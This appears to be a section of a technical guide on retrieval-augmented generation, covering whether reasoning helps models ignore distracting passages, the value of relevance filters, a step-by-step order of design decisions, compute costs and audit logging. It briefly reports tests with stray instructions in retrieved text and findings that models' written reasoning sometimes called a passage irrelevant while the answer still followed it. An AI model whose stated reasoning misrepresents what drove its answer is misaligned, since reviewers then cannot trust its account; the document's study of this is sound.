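### Models that reason before answering

In later tests by Cao and colleagues, switching reasoning off made models less robust. But the one reasoning model in their original comparison, o3-mini, had almost the same accuracy and robustness as GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. These two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that reasoning made no difference.

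Reasoning can also give a model more opportunity to act on irrelevant text. This may be why reasoning lowered the pass rate of some Qwen3 models in the stray-instruction tests by Su and colleagues. Those tests don't establish whether longer reasoning makes a model focus more on a misleading fact.

None of these experiments compared several reasoning lengths on the same passages, so they don't show that a model that already reasons would resist distraction better with a larger reasoning budget. A builder can test this by measuring $D$ and the time taken at each available reasoning setting.

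A relevance filter helps less if reasoning already makes the model ignore bad passages. Suppose a model can answer 80% of questions correctly without retrieval, and the search fails on 30% of questions. On industry questions, Havaldar and Santus measured harm rates from distracting passages of up to 4% for GPT-5 and 35% for Claude Sonnet 4. At those rates, a perfect filter could save at most about 1 point of accuracy for GPT-5 and 8 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Passages that are harder to ignore would raise both limits.

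Reasoning also blurs the line between implicit and explicit methods. A reasoning model may judge passages without being asked, while Yu and colleagues trained a model partly on notes containing explicit judgements, and it then wrote none itself. A builder will find it more useful to know whether a judgement can remove a passage, and whether anyone can rely on it as a record, than whether the method is called implicit or explicit.

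When a model's written reasoning calls a passage irrelevant, that doesn't prove the model ignored it. The models that Wang and colleagues tested sometimes recognised a mismatch and still gave the passage's answer. A filter's log is more dependable on one point, because a passage that the filter removed cannot have influenced the answer. The log doesn't show how the model used the remaining passages.

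### The order of decisions

A builder can avoid most unnecessary work by taking the decisions in this order:

1. **Choose the target.** Decide whether the system should fall back on the model's own knowledge, search again or abstain, since the value of a check depends on this choice.
2. **Measure the system without a check.** Find $N$, $G$, $D$ and $r$ on the same real questions, with the retriever, prompt and reasoning setting planned for the finished system.
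3. **Calculate the ceiling.** If the target is to fall back and $(1-r)(N-D)$ is only a point or so, a filter is not worth building for accuracy.
4. **Compare a better search.** Raising $r$ from 70% to 80% adds a tenth of $G - D$. That is 3.7 points for GPT-4 on AmbigQA, more than the illustrative filter gains.
5. **Consider fine-tuning.** If the weights are available and distracting passages do real damage, train on a mixture that resembles the system's own search results, then repeat the measurements.
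6. **Test a filter on labelled passages.** Measure $t$ and $f$ before building the rest of the system. If the formula predicts a gain, run the complete system with and without the filter on the same questions, because its errors may fall on the questions that matter most.

Compute time can change the choice between the last two steps. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, reranking 200 passages for each of about 11,000 questions took more than an hour and a half on eight GPUs, while search alone took ten minutes. Fine-tuning took about two hours on similar hardware, and they had to do it only once. A filter that scores ten passages would take much less time than that reranker, but its total compute time would still grow with every question.

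Some systems need a visible judgement of relevance even if it adds nothing to accuracy. A hospital may have to show which records supported an answer, and a bank may have to explain why its system used one version of a policy instead of another. In these cases the builder can run the check separately and store its result with the passage and the document version, without letting the check remove any passages. The model then keeps every gold passage, and a reviewer can look first at answers that relied on passages the check marked as irrelevant. The check can also run after the user receives the answer, so it need not slow the system down.

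If the rules forbid certain documents from influencing an answer, for example because they are out of date or belong to another patient, the system has to remove them before the model reads them. Dates, patient numbers and access permissions are better filters for this than a relevance score, since an outdated policy can still be relevant to the question.
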